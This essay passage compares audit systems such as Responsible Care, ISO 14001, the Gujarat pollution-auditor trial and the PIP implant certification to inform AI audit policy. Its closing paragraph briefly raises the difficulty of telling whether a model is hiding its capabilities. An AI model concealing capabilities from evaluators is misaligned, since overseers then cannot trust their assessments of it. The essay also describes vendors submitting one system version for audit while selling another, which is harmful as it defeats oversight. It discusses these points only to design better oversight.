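*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) argues that writing fixed standards can do harm. In less than a year, ChatGPT moved to a new underlying model and gained the ability to read and produce images. An audit standard written for the first version would have missed much of what the later one could do. Different organisations also write overlapping standards, and no one is responsible for withdrawing the obsolete ones.

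If a standard sets a numerical limit on bias and reducing bias costs money, companies have a reason to allow bias up to that limit. Published test questions can end up in a model's training data, and the model then does well because it was trained on the answers.

Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent board instead, with members from AI companies, audit firms, regulators and the public. They base it on the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which issues guidance when new accounting questions arise. The AI board would rely mainly on principles, with some minimum rules, and set up working groups for fields such as medicine.

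Suppose one of the board's principles is that auditors must test every part of a hiring tool that affects who gets an interview. A vendor adds a chatbot that questions applicants, and an auditor asks whether the audit has to cover it. The board could publish an answer within weeks, whereas an ISO committee could need years to change the text of a standard.

The speed would be valuable, but companies could ignore a purely voluntary AI board, whereas American securities law makes listed companies follow FASB's rules. Manheim and colleagues accept that regulators would often have to adopt the board's work. They also recognise that companies could capture a board, and a captured board that can change its rules quickly could weaken them within weeks.

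The objection to numerical limits is less convincing. Suppose a standard allows a gap of five percentage points between the shortlisting rates of older and younger applicants. A company with a gap of two points might let it grow to five, which is a real loss. But a company with a gap of 30 points would have to close most of it, while a principle such as "minimise unfair differences" might not lead it to change anything.

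### The rules around the auditor

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, deliberately leave open whether reform should come through law or self-regulation. They study finance, food, medicine, transport and other fields to learn what makes an audit work. They conclude that if a company chooses and pays its auditor, sets the scope and can ignore the findings, the audit may be no better than one by its own staff.

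The hiring-software company HireVue, for example, paid a consultancy, ORCAA, for an audit that reviewed the documentation for only one assessment and did not independently evaluate HireVue's data or models. HireVue also made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read the results.

Studies of audits in other fields suggest that auditors may be more lenient when they are paid by their clients or know them well. Car owners who can choose their inspector tend to choose a lenient one. In an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, auditors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before. But an auditor who changes clients too often loses useful knowledge, and the evidence on compulsory rotation is mixed.

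In one study, food inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60 per cent of the time about how to apply the health code. Training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent in a randomised trial. Raji and colleagues therefore favour accrediting AI auditors. They are less keen on state licences, because licences reduce the supply of services and the evidence is mixed on whether they improve quality.

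They also answer BSA's point about secrecy. Every audit system they surveyed gives auditors some access to confidential information. In its face recognition tests, the US standards institute NIST has companies run their models through a special software interface, so it can measure the models without seeing their designs. This would work for many tests of AI products, but not for an audit of how a company trained or monitored its models.

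### Self-regulation without outside auditors

The American chemical industry has tried something close to the self-assessment that BSA prefers. In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent.

In 1989, the chemical industry's main American trade association created a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but, like ISO/IEC 42001, let each company set its own targets. Companies assessed their own progress every year, and their chief executives signed the findings. The association could expel a company that kept ignoring the codes, but by 2000 it had never done so.

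In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox studied 3,606 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996. They used the emissions reports that American facilities must file with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of production.

Members of the association polluted more, relative to their sector, than non-members did. They also improved no faster after the programme began, and in some of the calculations they improved more slowly. The slower improvement was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, and members may have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their emissions more fully.

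The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. A member could have cited its own falling emissions as proof that Responsible Care worked, and only the comparison with non-members shows why that would have been wrong. AI companies' reports of their own progress under a voluntary code deserve the same caution.

*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) explains part of the problem with self-regulation. When one company pollutes, the whole industry's reputation suffers, so each company has a reason to leave the work of protecting that reputation to the others. A badly run company can also join a self-regulation program to benefit from the other members' good reputation.

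An industry representative told the student newspaper Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that a management system had since replaced the programme's codes and that a new security programme required third-party verification. King argues in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on outside pressure, such as the threat of regulation, and often use third parties to check compliance.

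### A voluntary standard with outside audits

ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, has the outside audits that Responsible Care lacked. It is also the closest precedent for ISO/IEC 42001, since it tells a company how to manage its environmental effects without setting emission limits. Companies can declare their own conformity, but ISO encourages them to get a third-party certificate.

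Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), examined 3,709 American facilities subject to clean-air rules, 151 of which were certified by the end of 2001. The average facility was in breach of the rules for about 2.7 of the 24 months in 2000 and 2001. They estimate that certification reduced the time in breach by 7.7 percentage points, or about 1.8 months, though the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from one week to almost three and a half months.

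Well-run plants may be more likely to seek certificates, so the researchers modelled which plants joined, using their past breaches, inspections, size and emissions, and adjusted the comparison accordingly. This is better than comparing the two groups directly, but unlike a randomised trial, it can't rule out hidden differences.

Other results are encouraging but uneven. In a second study of more than 3,000 facilities, *Covenants with weak swords* (2005), Potoski and Prakash found that certified plants cut their emissions more than others. In *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, Nemati, Zheng and Hu studied makers of transport equipment and found a reduction in on-site toxic releases among the 10 per cent of sites with the highest releases, but no reduction in off-site releases.

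Third-party audits may explain why ISO 14001 did better than Responsible Care. Potoski and Prakash suspect that outside audits discourage deliberate violations, while the management system catches violations that come from ignorance. But they did not test this directly, and the research on the two programmes covers different plants, years and outcomes.

More importantly for AI, the certified plants improved by obeying existing legal limits more often, and state inspectors were already checking those limits. The study is good evidence that a voluntary standard can help companies follow the law, but it provides no evidence that one could replace the law. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might similarly help a company comply with the EU AI Act. It would probably help less where the law sets no requirements and nobody outside the company collects figures on harm.

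### What happened when auditors in Gujarat stopped working for the plants

Requiring audits by law doesn't guarantee that they're useful either. In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial Indian state, required yearly audits of plants with high pollution potential. The rules for auditors looked strict. Members of an audit team needed relevant degrees, and the state regulator had to recertify the team every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row.

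Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try another system. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years:

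- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely the readings matched the engineers', from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

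Under the old rules, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit, and a suspicious number of readings fell just below that limit. The new rules made false passes 80 per cent less likely. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors.

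The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. This is probably because honest audits changed what plants did where they expected the regulator to penalise them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's electricity in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10 per cent of cases where it was under one and a half times the limit.

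The new rules were tested together, so nobody knows how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The trial lasted only two years, and the engineers might have started colluding with the auditors over a longer period. Duflo and colleagues put the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits, very tentatively, at $7,300.

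The Gujarat experiment is the strongest evidence in this debate because it used random assignment, and some of its findings should worry supporters of accreditation. Gujarat had a legal mandate, a numerical standard and officially certified auditors, yet almost a third of the readings were false passes. Accreditation assessors do more than Gujarat's regulator did, since they watch auditors at work. But an auditor who knows an assessor is in the room will probably be more careful than usual, whereas an unannounced second measurement tests work the auditor did unobserved.

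Rechecks could work well for some AI products. An auditor can store the exact version of a hiring tool and the test data so that a second auditor can run the same test, whereas a factory's pollution changes from day to day. If an auditor falsifies five reports a year and an oversight body checks a random 20 per cent of all reports, the body has about a 67 per cent chance of checking at least one of the falsified reports.

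Random assignment would be harder for the leading AI companies, because a new evaluator may need months to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when auditors need time to get to know a client. A central fund would still work with long assignments.

### The certified maker of faulty breast implants

Gujarat's audits failed at measuring pollution, whereas the outside assessor for Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French breast implant maker, never measured the product. European law required a notified body to approve the implants, and PIP chose the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. PIP's paperwork described an approved medical silicone, but the company filled many of its implants with a cheaper industrial gel.

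TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and always gave notice. It never examined the implants or the company's business records, such as invoices for silicone. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after an unusual number of implants had ruptured. By then, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants. A French court sentenced the company's founder to four years in prison in 2013.

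PIP was bankrupt, so patients looked to the certifier for compensation. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or inspect business records. But the body had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The Court left the conditions for claiming damages to national law.

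National courts disagreed. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later in 2017. In 2020, in a case brought by a health insurer, the same court held that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients, and sent the case back to a lower court. French courts also contradicted each other until the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021, eleven years after the fraud came to light.

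Liability that takes so long to establish does little to make auditors careful. The AI Act requires notified bodies to have liability insurance, but the insurer pays only if national law gives the injured person a claim. Legislators could state in advance what an AI auditor must check and whom it must compensate if it doesn't. They would need to set the amount of liability carefully, since unlimited liability could drive away the few auditors there are.

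The EU fixed the weakness in the inspections faster. Its 2017 regulation on medical devices requires notified bodies to make surprise visits at least once every five years and to test samples. The AI Act has no rule on surprise visits.

The same trick would be easy with software. A provider could give the notified body one version of a face recognition system and sell another. To catch this, the notified body could record a digital fingerprint of the version it tested and compare it with the fingerprint of the copy a customer runs. If the system runs on the provider's own servers, the notified body could send its test images through an ordinary customer account and check whether the answers match those from the original test.

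### Why some schemes worked better

| Scheme | Legal duty to have an outside audit | Who chose and paid the auditor | Independent check on the results | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care until 1996 | No | No outside auditor | None within the programme | Members improved no faster than non-members |
| ISO 14001 in the United States | No | The company | State inspectors visited the same plants | About 1.8 fewer months in breach over two years |
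| Gujarat, old rules | Yes | The plant | Very little | 29% of readings were false passes |
| Gujarat, new rules | Yes | Random choice, central fund | Engineers repeated 20% of readings | 80% fewer false passes, less pollution at the dirtiest plants |
| PIP | Yes | The manufacturer | None until French inspectors arrived | The fraud lasted for years |

Whether the law requires an audit does not explain why some audit systems succeed and others fail. Who pays the auditor does not explain it alone either, because companies paid for their own ISO 14001 audits and seem to have improved anyway. They may have improved because of state inspectors, since a company gains little from a lenient auditor if a government inspector might find the same violation soon after.

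In both the Gujarat trial and the ISO 14001 case, someone independent of the company could check the facts, and a regulator could punish any violations it found. The Responsible Care programme itself had neither safeguard. PIP faced severe penalties, but for years nobody looked where the evidence was.

Publishing audit results helps in some cases. To show that Responsible Care was not working, King and Lenox needed the emissions data that American plants had to publish. But Raji and colleagues cite a study of restaurant grades in ten jurisdictions, which found that grades crept upwards and that grading diverted inspectors from worse hazards.

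Approaches also differ on whether to publish faults that a company has already fixed. The PCAOB keeps its criticisms of an audit firm's quality control private if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months, which gives the firm a good reason to fix them. Manheim and colleagues want auditors of AI to report serious failures even after the developer corrects them, because a patch may not remove the underlying weakness and other developers could learn from it. Their rule is better for faults in an AI product that people have used, since those affected may have a claim, while the PCAOB's makes more sense for weaknesses in an auditor's own procedures.

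### When the law requires the audit and a standard says what to check

Finance already combines the two approaches. The law requires listed American companies to have an audit, FASB writes the accounting rules, and the PCAOB checks the auditors. Reporting on internal financial controls under the 2002 law costs listed companies an average of $2.2 million, according to a study that Raji and colleagues cite, so BSA is right to worry about small firms. Gujarat limited the burden by exempting plants that discharged little wastewater. An AI law could similarly exempt systems that affect few people. This is safer than exempting small companies, because a company with ten employees can sell a hiring tool that ranks a million applicants.

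After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that run American nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. Rees called the government regulator the "gorilla in the closet". The institute twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

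As in nuclear power, leading AI development involves only a few companies, and a serious accident at one would hurt them all. But nuclear operators faced little competition, so a company could admit a problem without losing customers to a rival, whereas AI developers compete hard for customers and staff. The White House Accord also lacks a regulator that can enforce it.

The EU AI Act lets providers of some biometric systems follow harmonised standards instead of using an outside assessor. The evidence from Gujarat counts against this, because it suggests that a clear limit is of little use unless someone reliable checks the measurements.

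In a stronger version for hiring software, legislators could decide which tools need an audit and how large a gap between groups is acceptable. A standards board would write the test and update it when the tools change. An oversight body would assign accredited auditors and pay them from a levy on vendors. It would also have a second auditor repeat some of the tests and would publish a summary of each result.

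The rechecks need not cost much. Suppose 200 vendors each need a $40,000 audit, and the oversight body repeats 20 per cent of the audits at $20,000 each. The audits cost $8 million, and the rechecks add $800,000, or 10 per cent. If the levy depends on sales, small vendors pay less than large ones.

This design addresses much of BSA's case, because it includes criteria, supervised auditors and a way to spread the cost. Writing the test would still take time, so audits should become mandatory only when the test is ready. The law would also need to specify who writes the test if the board misses its deadline, because otherwise companies would benefit from delaying the board.

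For the most advanced models, a law could already require audits of some plain facts, such as whether a developer's filters ran on every conversation. A second auditor checking the same logs should get nearly the same answer, so random rechecks would be meaningful.

The comparison with Gujarat does not hold for misalignment. Engineers who sample the same waste water can be expected to report similar numbers, but two experts who study the same model may disagree about whether it is hiding capabilities, even if both are honest and careful. Paying auditors for agreeing with a recheck would reward them for guessing what the other expert will write. And if a law required a pass or fail verdict, developers would seek out experts whose tests their models pass.
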